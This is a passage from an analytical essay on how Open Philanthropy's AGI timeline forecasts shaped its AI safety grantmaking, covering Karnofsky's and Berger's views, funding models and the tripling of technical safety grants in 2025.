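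The models mostly support him on how much to save. The foundation in the example lost only 2% by planning for the bottom of a range like his when the top was correct. The models also support him against those who wanted less work on policy. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model divides its money about equally between research and influence at every median date they tried, and the rising price of influence is a reason to buy some early. These results follow from their guesses about prices, and the record since then is mixed. Berger wrote that politicians were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, and that an organised lobby against safety regulation had appeared.

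Karnofsky compared giving out as much money as possible to pushing on a string. We can't use the models to check whether he was right, because extra spending in them always does at least some good. A real grant can do harm, for example by drawing more investors into AI. There may also have been little to fund. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who was otherwise discussing technical grants, didn't recall many projects in 2020 that were ready to spread the case for shorter timelines or higher risk.

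Karnofsky's argument is weaker if acting on short timelines is less valuable than people at Open Philanthropy assumed. One defence of its grants was that money can do more good if AI comes soon, so staff aimed at that case even if they thought it unlikely. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this. It argues that two common reasons for the belief, that short timelines get too little attention and that they make an AI takeover more likely, don't settle the matter. If a grant does about as much good whether AI comes soon or later, the probability of each case should determine where the money goes, and a mistaken probability matters more.

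He is also less convincing on when opportunities would appear. In November 2021, in the comments on Karnofsky's post about biological anchors, Kokotajlo wrote that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky replied that GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and "seemingly nobody" had got it to do economically useful work the way a person would. ChatGPT came out a year later. Someone who agreed with Kokotajlo would have expected AI systems to become good enough for useful safety experiments within a few years, and could have started looking in 2021 for grantees to run them.

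### Catching up after 2023

Technical safety is where that kind of preparation would have helped most. Berger wrote in March 2025 that his organisation was "playing catchup" in this area. It had been slow to see that better AI was making the research more useful, which was a failure of foresight, but not about the date of AGI. A funder whose median forecast for AGI was 2050 could still have noticed in 2023 that researchers finally had good models to study.

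Forecasts were not the main reason it was difficult to hire senior people either. Cotra, who managed the technical grants until 2024, already knew that time might be short. Her own median forecast had by then moved to about 2036, and she gave up the role partly to plan for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. Work on protecting AI companies' models from theft had a similar problem. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had recognised the importance of this work early but that nobody there had clearly been in charge of it in recent years.

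The technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. Much of this came through a call for proposals that had promised at least $40 million. Berger wrote that early in 2025 they saw that technical safety was now limited mainly by money and talent, rather than by a lack of useful lines of research. Berger and Oehlsen also described a severe shortage of talent and infrastructure across the field. Yet the funder added staff, published what it wanted to fund, simplified its approvals, and was able to more than triple its technical safety funding in a year. It could probably have made at least some of that increase in 2024.

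Shorter timelines may have contributed to the increase, but they don't seem to have been the main cause. In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because of shorter timelines. A major consideration was whether there were enough good projects to spend the money on quickly, a point Karnofsky had also made in 2023.

By March 2026 Berger had changed his mind about the forecasts, writing that people with short timelines had predicted much more accurately than he had, especially in recent months. He had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but it hadn't. His leadership team was now paying more attention to the possibility that AI would arrive soon, and a colleague, Claire Zabel, was building a team to prepare for it.

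This is the strongest evidence that expectations mattered, because Berger had been sole chief executive since July 2023. A leader who expects progress to slow has less reason to treat an unfilled post as an emergency. Open Philanthropy's late forecasts probably did more harm through delays of this kind than through grants it turned down because it thought AI was too far away.

More forecasting alone would not have fixed this. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left in 2025, and Berger wrote that he felt a growing need for researchers who could turn big-picture work into a grantmaking strategy. He thought there was a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety research and a plan for funding that research. He wrote that rebuilding a research team that could close the gap was a potential priority for 2026.
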